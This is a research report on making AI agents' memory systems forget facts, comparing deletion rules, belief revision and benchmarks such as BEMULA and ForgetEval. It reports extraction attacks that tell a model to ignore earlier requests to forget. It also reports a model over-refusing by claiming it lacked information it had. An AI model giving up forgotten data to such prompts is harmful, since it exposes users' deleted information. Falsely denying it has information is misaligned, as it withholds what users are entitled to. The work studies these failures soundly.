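DeLLM showed no measurable loss on the facts it was meant to keep, and on TOFU it answered more questions about them after the deletion. But a deletion could have removed useful replies without lowering the score, because the kept facts were all in the user's own messages and, under Ohrimenko's definition, only the model's replies can be tainted. This may not matter much in a chat about someone's job and pets, where the replies are mostly acknowledgements. It would matter more for a coding agent, whose memory consists largely of things the agent wrote, because the losses would fall on the kind of record that the experiment did not count.

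### Where the rule removes too much and too little

Suppose the payments team applies the rule to the line in its notes file. The agent loads that file at the start of every session, so the line has been in context for everything the agent has written since that Monday in November. The dependence set correctly contains the two vector entries, the summary and the checklist, but also a month of notes about shipping labels and database upgrades. Ohrimenko's advice to keep contexts small is hard to follow for a notes file meant to be loaded in every session.

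Ohrimenko acknowledges the problem and suggests ways to relax the rule. A system could follow the arrows for only a fixed number of steps, or estimate how much each message influenced a reply and ignore those with little effect. It could also show the user every message it would remove and ask for confirmation. If a summary is deleted, the system can write it again from the remaining sources.

The rule can also remove too little. It doesn't link user messages to each other, so when a user deletes "I live in Paris", the agent keeps "I usually run next to river Seine", which still suggests Paris. Zhang and colleagues found the same gap on a larger scale in their experiments with MemCut. The rule also doesn't delete the sources of a deleted item, so deleting the notes line leaves Monday's three test logs, and the agent can form the belief again from them.

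### When a conclusion has another ground

The rule treats presence in the context as if it were a reason. Some older AI programs recorded the reasons themselves. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described a program that runs alongside a problem solver and stores each belief with its justifications. Each justification has two lists, one of beliefs that must currently be held and one of beliefs that must not be. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications is satisfied and "out" otherwise, and a chain of justifications may not be circular.

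The second list fits the payments case well. The justification for "the payments tests are unreliable" would require the three failures to be in and any known outage to be out. Once someone records the network fault, the justification fails and the conclusion goes out, while the logs stay unchanged. The conclusion stays out as long as that record remains, so the agent does not rebuild it at the next consolidation. Doyle's program keeps beliefs that are out in case they come back in, so in this report's terms it suppresses a conclusion rather than deleting it.

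Now suppose the checklist's exception for payments has two independent grounds, the line in the notes and a message from the bank saying that its practice server will be closed on 4 December, the day of the next release. Either alone would be enough for the agent to let that release go ahead despite failing payments tests. The team then withdraws the line in the notes.

Ohrimenko's rule removes the exception, because the agent had the notes in context when it wrote the checklist. As a result, on 4 December the agent delays the release over failures that the bank had announced in advance. Truth maintenance keeps the exception, because the bank's message still justifies it.

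Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) gets the same result by a different method. It labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. The exception has two such sets, {notes line} and {bank's message}, and holds as long as either remains. If the agent had needed both assumptions, the label would contain the single set {notes line, bank's message}, and withdrawing either assumption would remove the exception. These labels have the same form as the sufficient sets in MemCut.

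AGM, the standard model of belief revision, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, giving up a belief is called contraction. The result must no longer imply that belief, must add nothing new, and should otherwise keep as much as possible. One way to do this is to find the largest subsets of the original beliefs that do not imply the unwanted one. When there are several, a selection function picks the best ones, and the result contains the beliefs they share.

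For a collection of sentences like an agent's store, let u stand for "the payments tests are unreliable", b for "the bank's server is closed on release day" and c for the exception. The store holds

{u, b, if u then c, if b then c}

Removing only u leaves the largest part that does not imply u. That part still contains b and "if b then c", so the exception survives, as it does under truth maintenance.

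The two approaches differ when there is no message from the bank. Truth maintenance then marks the exception as out, because its only justification has failed. Contraction would also drop it if c had never been written down as a separate sentence. But the checklist is a separate document, so the store is {u, if u then c, c}. Removing u alone is enough to stop the store implying u. Contraction gives up as little as possible, and this form of it does not mark c as a consequence of u, so c stays.

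| Rule | Bank's message still stands | No other ground |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything tainted | Exception deleted | Exception deleted |
| Truth maintenance | Exception stays in | Exception goes out but remains stored |
| Contraction of a store in which the exception is its own sentence | Exception stays | Exception stays |

In AGM's original setting, a belief set contains everything that follows from it, which further complicates removing a belief u. Anyone who believes u also believes "if c then u", because a conditional with a true conclusion is true. Keeping both c and that conditional would bring u back, so one of them must be removed too. Which one depends on an ordering of how firmly the agent holds each sentence. For a developer, contraction defines what a good result looks like but doesn't specify where the ordering should come from.

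Truth maintenance is the best fit for a false conclusion, provided the second ground is independent. The weekly summary lists payments under known noise and could be mistaken for independent support, but the agent wrote it from the notes. Doyle's ban on circular support does not prevent this mistake by itself. The system must also record that the summary derives from the line, so that it retracts the summary when it retracts the line.

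Truth maintenance is too lenient for secrets. Suppose the notes line had named the firm that the shop plans to buy. The bank's message might still justify the exception, but the agent wrote the exception with the firm's name in its context and might have copied the name into the text. The team would need to delete the entry or rewrite it in a session that has only the bank's message. Rewriting is also advisable for the payments belief, because the checklist reads "except payments" with no date, whereas the bank's message supports an exception for one day.

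### From context to reasons

Doyle could rely on a problem solver that reported each inference to his program, but a language model doesn't report its inferences this way. Its context shows only which records it could have used, and any explanation it gives may not match what influenced the answer.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tries to close this gap by having a language model judge which records materially support which others. In a controlled test in which some stored facts changed, repairing the whole closure required rewriting 10.8 records per episode from their sources, although almost half of them did not need repair. Following only the arrows that the model judged material required rewriting 6.0 records per episode and still repaired 97% to 100% of those that had become wrong.

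The same paper describes an earlier policy that takes less work and keeps any derived record with at least one untouched parent. This resembles truth maintenance but can fail badly. The agent wrote the checklist from the notes line and a list of the shop's test suites. Because the list has not changed, the policy would keep the exception, even though a list of suites is no reason to ignore one of them. In Doyle's system, a justification fails when any belief it requires is no longer held. The agent would need both the line and the list to write "every test except payments", so that justification would fail without the line.

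Another policy comes from research on incremental computation, which tries to recompute only what a change affects. The system rewrites the records written directly from a corrected one, and continues past a rewritten record only if it has changed. For example, it goes on to whatever the agent wrote from a summary if the corrected summary no longer mentions payments, but stops at a note on shipping labels that is unchanged. Language models seldom produce the same wording twice, so here too a model has to judge whether the meaning has changed.

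### Withdrawing first, then rebuilding

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents' memories that may withdraw more records than necessary but then restores what it can. When someone deletes or corrects a source, or when a tool that a stored procedure relies on changes, the system first withdraws every record derived from that source or tool, and the agent cannot load any of them during the repair. The system then writes replacements from the sources that are still valid and from replacements it has already prepared. It puts a replacement into use only after validating it, and only if everything the replacement derives from is also in use.

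In the payments case, when the team corrects the line in the notes, the system immediately stops using the two vector entries, the weekly summary and the checklist. It writes a new summary from the corrected line and the rest of that week's records, then a new checklist from that summary. Until it finishes, the agent has no checklist, which is inconvenient but safer than having the old one.

Rebuilding costs money, and some records may not be worth it. MemoRepair gives each candidate i a value w and a cost c and chooses which to publish so as to maximise

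Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the system publishes candidate i and 0 if it does not, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. No record may be published without those it was built from. Take λ = 0.3, the default. Let the new summary have value 1 and cost 10, and the new checklist value 6 and cost 5 (the figures are invented). The summary alone scores 1 − 3 = −2, so it would not be worth rebuilding for its own sake. The checklist scores 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 but needs the summary, and together they score 2.5, so the system publishes both. With hundreds of records nobody could check every combination, but Zhao and colleagues show that the problem reduces to finding a minimum cut in a network, the cheapest set of links whose removal separates two points. Standard algorithms solve that exactly.

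On two benchmarks, ToolBench and MemoryArena, systems that did not repair derived records exposed the agent to invalid memories in 69.8% to 94.3% of cases, compared with zero for MemoRepair. This result assumes complete provenance, which is hard to obtain. With complete provenance, zero is close to guaranteed because the system withdraws every record the bad source could have affected before the agent can load any of them. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) adds that MemoRepair takes its values and costs as given, and that it checks repaired records before returning them to use but does not check the agent's later actions.

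MemoRepair's measure of success counts any record in the closure that is not withdrawn as a leak. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* points out that, by this measure, following only material support would leak 44% to 45% of the closure while leaving almost nothing wrong in memory. The measure is too strict for the payments belief, because a note on shipping labels isn't harmful just because the agent had the line in context when it wrote the note. But it is about right for a secret, since a record can repeat a name that played no part in its conclusion.

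Removing only the original memory or only its copies fails. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an AI travel agent whose memory contained another user's correction, which changed a flight's airline from ANA to Qantas. The agent had already copied Qantas into its summary of active flights. One repair method removed the summary but left the wrong memory it came from. Another, which used a language model as judge, fixed the immediate answer but left the summary, and the error came back. Deleting everything the agent had retrieved for the question restored ANA but also deleted four of the ten valid memories. The paper's method deleted the wrong memory, rewrote the summary from the correct memory and left the unrelated travel memories alone.

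*MemTX* (2026) extends this kind of repair from memory to actions. When a belief turns out to be wrong, its system revokes the beliefs derived from it and sets aside summaries, profiles and index entries until it can rebuild them from surviving sources. It also traces the actions that followed from the belief. If an action can be reversed, the system logs an obligation to reverse it. Otherwise, it records a leaked effect. It too covers only recorded derivations. If the shop's agent has already let through a release with a real payments fault, the team can restore the previous version, but customers charged twice in the meantime will need refunds.

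## Asking six memory systems to forget a fact held in near-duplicate entries

Many vector stores don't record where their entries came from, so removing a belief from one requires searching for it by meaning and deciding how close a match must be before deleting it. The payments team has two entries to find this way.

### How one belief becomes several entries

Near-duplicate entries usually arise because an agent records a conclusion after one session and records it again, in different words, after the next. Not every store compares new entries with old ones and merges the duplicates. Mem0, an open-source memory library, used to do this but has stopped. According to its migration guide, it now only adds entries, and when a fact changes it stores the new version beside the old one. Mem0's developers explained that overwriting had sometimes erased important details and deleting had sometimes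 removed information that mattered later. The release, which also changed how the software searches, raised Mem0's scores from 71.4 to 91.6 on LoCoMo and from 67.8 to 93.4 on LongMemEval, two memory tests that don't check whether an outdated fact is gone.

Some systems also keep one piece of information in several forms, such as the original message, an extracted fact and a compressed note. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* that deleting one form leaves the others in place.

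Waiting for old entries to fade does not solve the problem. Ding and colleagues found that most work on forgetting uses decay, which lowers the rank of records the agent seldom uses but still lets the right query retrieve them. Decay would work especially badly on the payments belief, because the agent uses that belief every time a payments test fails.

### Purging by similarity

A purge by similarity has three steps. The system embeds the request, ranks the stored entries by their cosine similarity to it, and deletes every entry at or above a threshold. Suppose the team asks its store to "forget that the payments tests are unreliable", and the store holds five entries (the similarities are invented):

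| Entry | Text | Similarity | States the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | payment test suite is flaky, safe to skip | 0.84 | Yes |
| B | the payments tests take nine minutes to run | 0.66 | No |
| C | red payments runs usually mean nothing | 0.58 | Yes |
| D | the login tests are flaky on old browsers | 0.51 | No |
| E | print shipping labels on A6 paper | 0.09 | No |

Entry C means the same as the request but shares only the word "payments" with it. Entry B shares the phrase "the payments tests" with the request but states an unrelated fact about running time. Precision and recall measure how well a threshold works. Precision is the share of deleted entries that state the belief, and recall is the share of entries stating the belief that the purge deletes.

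| Threshold | Entries deleted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | A | 1/1 = 100% | 1/2 = 50% |
| 0.55 | A, B, C | 2/3 = 67% | 2/2 = 100% |

The higher threshold under-deletes by leaving the paraphrase in the store, while the lower one over-deletes by removing the running time. No threshold avoids both errors, because the running time (B) ranks above the paraphrase (C). Ohrimenko found the same trade-off when testing thresholds on real embeddings.

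A language model that reads the entries could tell B from C, but only if the search retrieves C. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters for the secrets in MemCut, a harder case because the remaining messages only imply the secret. After deleting the messages that stated it, they retrieved twenty candidates for each request and deleted ten more messages from among them. When the ten were chosen by search rank, models given the surviving evidence could still recover 48% to 86% of the secrets. When a language model chose them, the range was 39% to 76%. Deleting all twenty candidates reduced recovery by at most another 6.5 points, whereas choosing ten from sixty candidates instead of twenty reduced it by 12.5 to 23.9 points. The main problem was therefore that the search missed evidence, since the twenty candidates included only about half of it on average.

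Testing through the store's own search again underestimated how much remained. After the language model chose what to delete from the plain store of single messages, questions asked through that search recovered 8% to 11% of the secrets, while models given the surviving evidence directly recovered 41% to 46%.

A threshold may stop working after an upgrade. Mem0's new version combines cosine similarity with keyword and name matching into a single score, and developers should retune any fixed cut-offs, according to its migration guide. Previewing the matches is safer than relying on a threshold alone. Supermemory, a commercial memory service, warns in its documentation that a broad request can select more than the user intends. It lets developers list the matches first and then delete exactly those entries by their identifiers. Repeating the search to delete them could select different entries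 if the store had changed in the meantime. Each request covers at most 100 entries.

How low to set the threshold depends on which error does more harm. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, studied systems that delete facts classified as stale. With perfect classification, deletion raised accuracy by 0.186 to 0.230 across three models. With the least reliable classification tested, it lowered accuracy by 0.176 to 0.181. Wrongly deleting a fact that a question depended on did significantly more damage than wrongly keeping a stale one, so Vinayaka recommends keeping facts unless the developer has measured the risk on similar data. This advice suits routine cleanup, where nobody has asked for a deletion. When the fact is a secret, leaving even one paraphrase in memory is a failure, and a worse one than losing a note about running times.

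### What BEMULA asks systems to forget

Most users who want an AI agent to forget something type "please forget that" and rely on the software to do the rest. Xie and colleagues built the BEMULA benchmark to test whether this works. It contains 50 long dialogues, each with an invented user, and 135 requests to forget something. The dialogues range from about 100 turns to 3,500, spread over as many as 36 sessions.

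| Type of request | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a favourite cycling trail |
| A whole category | 26 | All financial information |
| An inferred fact | 13 | How long the user has lived at their address, which they never stated |
| A period of time | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
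| A replacement | 21 | A taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, now changed to Italian |

A language model wrote roughly sixty facts for each user. Other model calls then played the user and the assistant, and checked that the planned facts came up. The requests to forget range from blunt commands to hints that avoid words like "delete", but all make clear that the assistant must not keep the information. In every case the assistant replies that it has forgotten, without repeating the fact, and the memory system must then actually forget it.

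### Why the test needs control dialogues

If the test looked only at answers after the request, a system that never stored a fact would get full marks for forgetting it, and so would a system that deleted its entire memory. Each BEMULA dialogue therefore has a control version, identical except that small talk of similar length replaces each request and the assistant's confirmation. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could state that fact in the control.

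LangMem, one of the systems tested, gave only 21.9% of the target facts in the control when it ran on the small model Qwen3-32B. A test without controls would have counted most of the missing facts as successfully forgotten.

BEMULA's control agent receives the fact but no request to forget it. Comparing it with an agent that was asked to forget shows what the request changed, but not whether that agent ended up as if it had never known the fact. Testing that would require a control agent that never received the fact.

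The benchmark's 1,742 questions form five suites:

| Suite | Questions | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 224 | In the control, the system states the fact |
| Efficacy | 224 | After the request, it reports that the fact is unavailable, or gives the new value for a replacement |
| Preservation | 150 | It still knows facts that no request mentioned |
| Relearning | 114 | It can learn a new fact of the same kind |
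| Attack | 1,030 | It does not reveal the fact under five kinds of indirect or manipulative questioning |

The system answers each question in a fresh session, so the answer has to come from memory. A preserved fact counts only if the system also knew it in the control, and a resisted attack counts only if the same attack extracted the fact in the control.

The request pass rate is the strictest measure. A request passes only if the system gets every question about it right, along with all three preservation questions for that dialogue. A request about one fact normally involves eleven questions, eight of which also need a second answer from the control. If a system got each of those nineteen answers right nine times in ten, independently, it would pass only about 14% of such requests. A low pass rate can therefore hide partial success, so Xie and colleagues also calculate a more forgiving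 overall score:

score = √(efficacy × attack resistance) × √(preservation × relearning)

For example, LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored √(0.406 × 0.357) × √(0.740 × 0.895), or about 0.31. Because the formula multiplies the four results, a system that wipes its whole memory scores zero, and so does one that forgets nothing.

### What a forget request does inside each system

The researchers send the request to forget as an ordinary message instead of calling a delete function themselves. The system has to act on it through whatever process it uses to write memories.

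**Naive RAG** stores every message with its embedding and retrieves the five most similar to each question. It cannot delete anything, and it stores the forget request too. A request such as "please forget that I had a check-up in December 2024" therefore adds another near-duplicate entry.

**Mem0** can delete memories in principle. The paper *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a language model extracts facts from each new exchange, using a summary of the conversation and the last ten messages as background. For each fact, the system finds the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, update a memory, delete a memory or do nothing. The model is meant to delete a memory when new information contradicts it. A request to forget a check-up doesn't contradict the memory that it took place, which may be why the model so rarely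 deletes anything in response. The current version of Mem0 has dropped the update and delete choices, so an ordinary message can only add to the store.

**A-MEM** writes a note for each message. A language model adds keywords, tags and a description of the context, and the system embeds these together with the original text (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A-MEM*). The system then finds the most similar older notes, and the model decides which to link and whether to rewrite their context, keywords and tags. A-MEM never deletes a note during a dialogue, but a forget request can lead the model to rewrite the notes that contain the fact.

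**LangMem** is the only one of the six that lets its model remove entries at any point in a dialogue. According to the reference page from LangChain, which makes the library, deletion is off by default and is meant for outdated or contradicted memories. Xie and colleagues turned it on, but LangMem can still remove only the notes that its search retrieves for the current batch of messages, so a paraphrase that the search misses will survive.

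**LightMem** adds entries during the dialogue but updates and merges them in a separate offline process, which runs too late for the request to forget. **SimpleMem** compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. A request can affect only the notes for the stretch that contains it, so facts from earlier sessions stay unchanged.

The researchers also tested a model that had no separate memory and received the **full history** of the conversation. Nothing can be deleted in this setup, so the model can only suppress the fact by following the instruction to disregard part of its context.

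### Almost every request failed

LangMem on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest pass rate, at 1.5% (two of 135 requests). SimpleMem and the full history each passed one request with the same model. Every other combination of system and model passed none.

The separate results show how the systems failed. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and the second for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

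| System | Retention | Efficacy | Preservation | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.4 / 75.0 | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 |
| Naive RAG | 75.9 / 72.8 | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 12.9 / 11.8 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 / 87.9 | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 / 73.2 | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 |
| LangMem | 50.4 / 92.0 | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 |
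| LightMem | 92.9 / 94.6 | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 18.0 / 10.4 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 / 90.6 | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 18.7 / 20.0 |

Most of the memory systems deleted too little. Mem0 is the clearest case, because it remembered about nine in ten target facts in the control but forgot few of them on request. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it forgot none of the facts in the single-fact requests, and its wrong answers usually stated the fact outright. A-MEM did better on these requests, at 46.2% with the same model, probably because of its rewriting step.

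LangMem deleted more than it was asked to. With GPT-5.6-Luna, its preservation fell to 20.0%, and the deleted memories included the user's street address, which no request had mentioned. The forget requests may not have caused all of this loss. A fact counts as preserved only if the system could also state it in the control, which had no forget requests, and LangMem could state only half the target facts in that control. Preservation can also be low without any deletion. Naive RAG removes nothing, but it scored about 65% because its search often failed to find the answer.

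LangMem did far better at keeping other facts with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the choice of model matters about as much as the design of the store. Its deletions also became less reliable as dialogues grew, with efficacy under GPT-5.6-Luna falling from 66.7% in the shortest fifth to 21.9% in the longest. This decline is to be expected when a system can delete only what a search retrieves and the store keeps growing.

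With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the full history had the highest efficacy of all, although nothing had been removed from the context. The model tended to refuse too much, and in 66 of its 81 preservation failures it answered that it didn't have the information. BEMULA scores only the answers, not the contents of the store, so a refusal can score the same as a deletion. The attack questions expose some of these cases. GPT-5.6-Luna, given the full history, resisted only 9.7% of attacks that began by telling it to ignore earlier requests to forget.

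The memory stores leaked the fact without any such trick. Indirect questions extracted it from Mem0 in nearly every case with GPT-5.6-Luna, and yes-or-no guesses also worked well on most stores. If a search still returns the entry, nothing prevents the model from revealing it.

Requests covering a category or a period of time were the hardest, and only LangMem and the full history ever exceeded 30% on them. Similarity search is poorly suited to such requests because a phrase like "everything around June 2024" has little in common with a note about changing jobs, even if the change happened that month. Filtering the entries by date would work better if the system stored the date of the event as well as the date of the conversation.

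### Replacement hides the old value

With the two stronger models, every system had an efficacy of at least 61.9% on replacements, but efficacy here measures only whether the model gives the new value, so a system can score well without deleting the old one. If a user who has switched to Italian restaurants asks what kinds of restaurant they like, the system can retrieve the latest statement and the model can answer "Italian" while the old preference is still in the store.

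The attack questions tested whether the old value could still be recovered, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of them. A-MEM, which can overwrite a note but not delete one, shows the same contrast. It did well on replacements but failed most requests to delete. Xu and colleagues' description of A-MEM suggests that the old value might survive a rewrite because the model does not revise the note's original text.

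For the payments belief, the leftover entry matters even though nobody will try to extract it. Suppose the team adds a correction saying that a network fault caused the failures in November. A question about the reliability of the payments tests would probably retrieve it. But the agent usually searches its memory when a run fails, and a query like "payments run is red" is closer to the leftover entry, "red payments runs usually mean nothing", than to the correction. The agent can therefore answer correctly when tested and still ignore the next real fault.

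### When the store receives a direct command

In BEMULA, the system must recognise that a message calls for a deletion and then delete the right entries. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tests only the second task. Its test suite, ForgetEval, includes 385 difficult cases in ten categories, which Yang ran on thirteen configurations of memory stores. In each case, the test program stores some facts, directly commands the store to replace, withdraw or purge something, and then runs one search. The store passes if the top ten results contain every required string and no forbidden one.

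The table shows the percentage of cases passed in six of the categories. Lethe is Yang's own store. The LangGraph store is a simple store from the company behind LangMem and lacks LangMem's model-driven memory management. Mem0 appears twice, once storing text exactly as given and once using a language model to extract the facts.

| Task | Lethe | LangGraph | Mem0, text as given | Mem0, extracted facts | A-MEM | LangGraph plus model |
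|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purge one of two similar identifiers | 82 | 69 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| Purge an identifier written in several ways | 5 | 5 | 47 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Purge a name written in another script | 0 | 3 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replace a fact with a differently worded one | 82 | 82 | 82 | 0 | 82 | 82 |
| Replace a series of dated facts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
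| Change one of two facts in the same entry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 85 |

The top two rows show the threshold problem again. Lethe matches words when it purges, so it can delete the address alice@x and keep alice.smith@x, but it misses the same identifier with different spacing or capitals. A-MEM catches every spelling but fails every case where a similar identifier should survive. Yang attributes its success with spellings partly to the tags a language model writes. However, OpenMemory, which uses no language model for retrieval, scored 97% on the same task, so vector similarity seems to be enough to match different spellings. That similarity would also explain why such stores confuse different identifiers.

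In the last column, a language model reads each command and plans which entries to delete or rewrite. This raised the LangGraph store's overall result from 62.9% to 93.2% with DeepSeek-V3 and to 75.8% with Qwen-2.5-72B. The gain was also smaller on 77 cases written by four outside contributors, where the store went from 32.5% to 50.6%. A full run on Lethe with the same addition cost about 17 cents and took 2.3 seconds per case.

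ForgetEval and BEMULA both find that Mem0's automatic process keeps old facts. In ForgetEval, turning on extraction reduced Mem0's success at differently worded replacements from 82% to zero, because it stored the new fact beside the old one. Both studies also find that memory stores can delete too little or too much, and that having a model read the entries during deletion can help. In BEMULA, LangMem works this way and had the highest efficacy of the memory stores.

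The studies differ most on how well ordinary stores delete. Lethe, the LangGraph store and Mem0 with its text as given passed 63% to 68% of ForgetEval's cases, while almost nothing passed in BEMULA. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since ForgetEval checks one search and BEMULA asks many questions. The way deletion is triggered also matters. Yang's test program called A-MEM's delete function directly, but nothing in BEMULA calls it, so A-MEM cannot delete there. Much of the failure in BEMULA therefore comes from not connecting the user's request to a delete function that already exists.

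A development team can supply that link itself. The payments team can search its store with several queries, such as "payments tests", "red run" and "safe to skip", and read every result, including weak matches. It can then delete the two entries by their identifiers and repeat the searches. For a store of a few thousand entries, this takes an afternoon at most, and it does not depend on the agent interpreting the request correctly.

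### Synthetic dialogues and automatic scoring

A single process run with GPT-5.6-Luna generated all of BEMULA's dialogues, and the same model was among those tested. Real users may mention a fact in passing, contradict themselves, or ask for a deletion so vaguely that even a person would have to check what they meant. The benchmark excludes the vaguest requests by design, so real requests could be harder to handle. The researchers inspected ten of the 50 dialogues by hand, along with their 388 questions.

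The sample is large enough for the main finding but too small for some of the comparisons. Resampling the dialogues gave 95% intervals that reached no higher than 60.2% for any system's efficacy and 41.4% for any system's attack resistance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem's overall score was 2.5 points higher than the full history's, but the interval ran from −2.4 to 7.6, so the two are statistically tied. The results for inferred facts come from only 13 requests.

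DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged every answer, including its own. In a check of 100 verdicts, a human annotator agreed with 98. The judge rejected one of the 54 answers that the annotator considered correct. Each single-fact request depends on nineteen verdicts, so at that rate a system that handled every such request perfectly would still be marked as failing about 30% of them. These errors make the pass rate less reliable, but they cannot explain results near zero.

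ForgetEval matches strings instead of using a judge, which causes other errors. A search for a forbidden "12345" also finds it inside a legitimate "123456". Yang had another model review 50 of Lethe's failures, and 15 turned out to be scoring mistakes, including all seven of its failures with similar identifiers. The same flaw cannot explain A-MEM's zero on those cases, since Lethe passed 32 of the 39 under the same scoring. DeepSeek-V3, the model that did so well at planning deletions, also drafted 253 of the 385 test cases. But adding it to the LangGraph store helped even more on the 132 cases written by people, raising the store's result from 52.3% to 98.5%.

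BEMULA covers only conversation. Xie and colleagues note that agents with tools can also leave a forgotten value in caches, logs and outside services. The number of copies may also differ. BEMULA's users mention a target fact 2.5 times on average, and never more than five times, before asking the system to forget it. A coding agent that writes up its work after every session could restate the payments belief that often in a week.

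## Summaries that still reveal a deleted record

Suppose the payments team has deleted the line in the notes file and both vector entries but overlooked the weekly summary, which still lists payments under known noise. The harm a leftover summary does depends on how much of the deleted record the agent can recover from it. Researchers have measured this mostly with random codes, which are easy to score but behave differently from a conclusion about tests.

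### Exposed, deleted and never exposed

For AfterDeleteBench, Saleh and colleagues invented 200 user profiles for each of two test sets. Each profile had a private code, which the agent received in its messages. They made a summary by joining the text of all the stored records word for word, then deleted the message that disclosed the code. The summary stayed because it was a separate item in the store. They then put everything left in memory into the model's prompt and asked for the code directly.

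The never-exposed control gets a neutral message in place of the disclosure and is otherwise identical. Both agents run on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The recovery gap is the difference between them:

recovery gap = share of codes recovered after exposure and deletion − share recovered without exposure

The exposed agent recovered 136 of 200 codes on the first test set and 128 of 200 on the second, which used new kinds of code and wording. The never-exposed agent recovered none, so the gaps were 0.680 and 0.640, and guessing cannot explain them. When the store held only separate messages and no summary, the exposed agent also recovered none, which suggests that the summary was the source.

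The misses in the remaining third came from the model's failure to give the right answer, not from deletion, because the summary still contained the full text of the deleted message. To measure the effect of deletion itself, the benchmark would need a third agent that received the code and kept it.

Choosing questions more cleverly made little difference. The researchers tried eight ways of choosing them, including two policies trained by reinforcement learning, which did no better than a fixed script. Of the 3,088 recoveries, 3,081 came on the first question.

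### Putting a code back together

In 50 of the 200 profiles in each set, several records held one part of the code each, and the model never produced the whole code. But a fact is not necessarily safe when no single record states it, as the earlier experiment with separately stored parts and a public joining rule shows. Each code in that experiment consisted of a region, a memorable word and a number, and none of the 1,248 altered memories contained a complete code.

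The table gives the percentage of codes that each model reproduced exactly, on the first and second test sets.

| Model | Complete code in memory | All three parts, stored separately | Two parts, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 / 59 | 82 / 62 | 0 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 72 | 99 / 86 | 0 / 0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 96 / 97 | 92 / 92 | 0 / 0 |

Splitting the code did not consistently protect it, and Qwen recovered it more often from the parts than from the whole. The zeros in the last column overstate the protection because the score counts only complete codes. With the number missing, the models still gave the region and the word in 66% to 100% of cases.

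### Rebuilding old summaries and filtering new entries

Saleh and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, deleting the closure of the message, removed every summary that had drawn on the message and, where other sources remained, built a new summary from them. Recovery of the codes fell to zero in every setting where deleting the message alone had left some recoverable.

This worked because the benchmark records every source of every summary. It also makes summaries only by joining text, so a summary built without the message cannot contain its words. Neither condition is guaranteed when an agent writes summaries freely from whatever is in its context, so the researchers treat their result as an upper limit on what provenance can achieve. They found no loss on 100 harmless tasks, but every answer had support elsewhere in memory, so this check could hardly have detected a loss.

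The second remedy was a filter on new entries. At deletion, the system stored a keyed fingerprint of the code and later compared each proposed entry with that fingerprint. In every case, the filter stopped the agent from saving the code again. Yet on the first test set, a scripted series of questions recovered 73.5% of the codes with or without the filter, because the summary already contained them. In a fresh session with the filter on, the agent still gave the code in 68% of cases.

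Blocking new entries helps somewhat. When Qwen was prevented from saving a recovered code, it repeated the code in 64 of 76 fresh sessions, compared with all 76 when it could save it. The other two models showed no consistent effect. But the filter requires an exact match, so changing the capitalization gets past it. It would be useless against the payments belief, which the agent words differently each time.

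### Correct answers that scored as failures

The first runs with Mistral and Phi-3 recorded no recovery. The researchers had asked for the answer in a nested field, but their scoring program read a top-level field. They had not kept the replies from those runs. When they repeated the test on new profiles and saved the replies, the score was again zero, but the code appeared in 77 of Mistral's 104 replies on the first test set and in 78 of Phi-3's.

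Once the prompt specified the field that the program read, two scores rose to 75 and 78 of 104, but Qwen's fell from 73 to 64. Correcting the format therefore does not always raise the measured leak.

The same fault could reverse a finding. Under the mismatched format, Qwen appeared less likely to repeat the code in a new session when the code had been saved (55 correct answers out of 76) than when it had not (72 out of 76), but all 76 replies contained the code in both conditions. Anyone testing a deletion should therefore keep the raw replies and search them for the secret. Running the test first on an agent that certainly has the secret also helps, because if the test scores zero there, it cannot show whether a deletion worked.

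### Five ways to delete

A summary made of joined text keeps everything, whereas an agent's summary usually leaves things out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, had language models write the summaries. They planted three random codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in each of a set of long chat histories. The memory then held the original messages, a list of key facts, or one sentence per session. They compared five deletion modes:

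| Mode | Original messages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Raw only | Code removed, old embeddings kept | Unchanged |
| Raw plus re-summarising | Code removed, new embeddings | Written again from the cleaned messages |
| Full purge | Code removed, new embeddings, empty entries dropped | Same treatment |
| Tombstone | Code replaced by "[REDACTED]", new embeddings | Same treatment |

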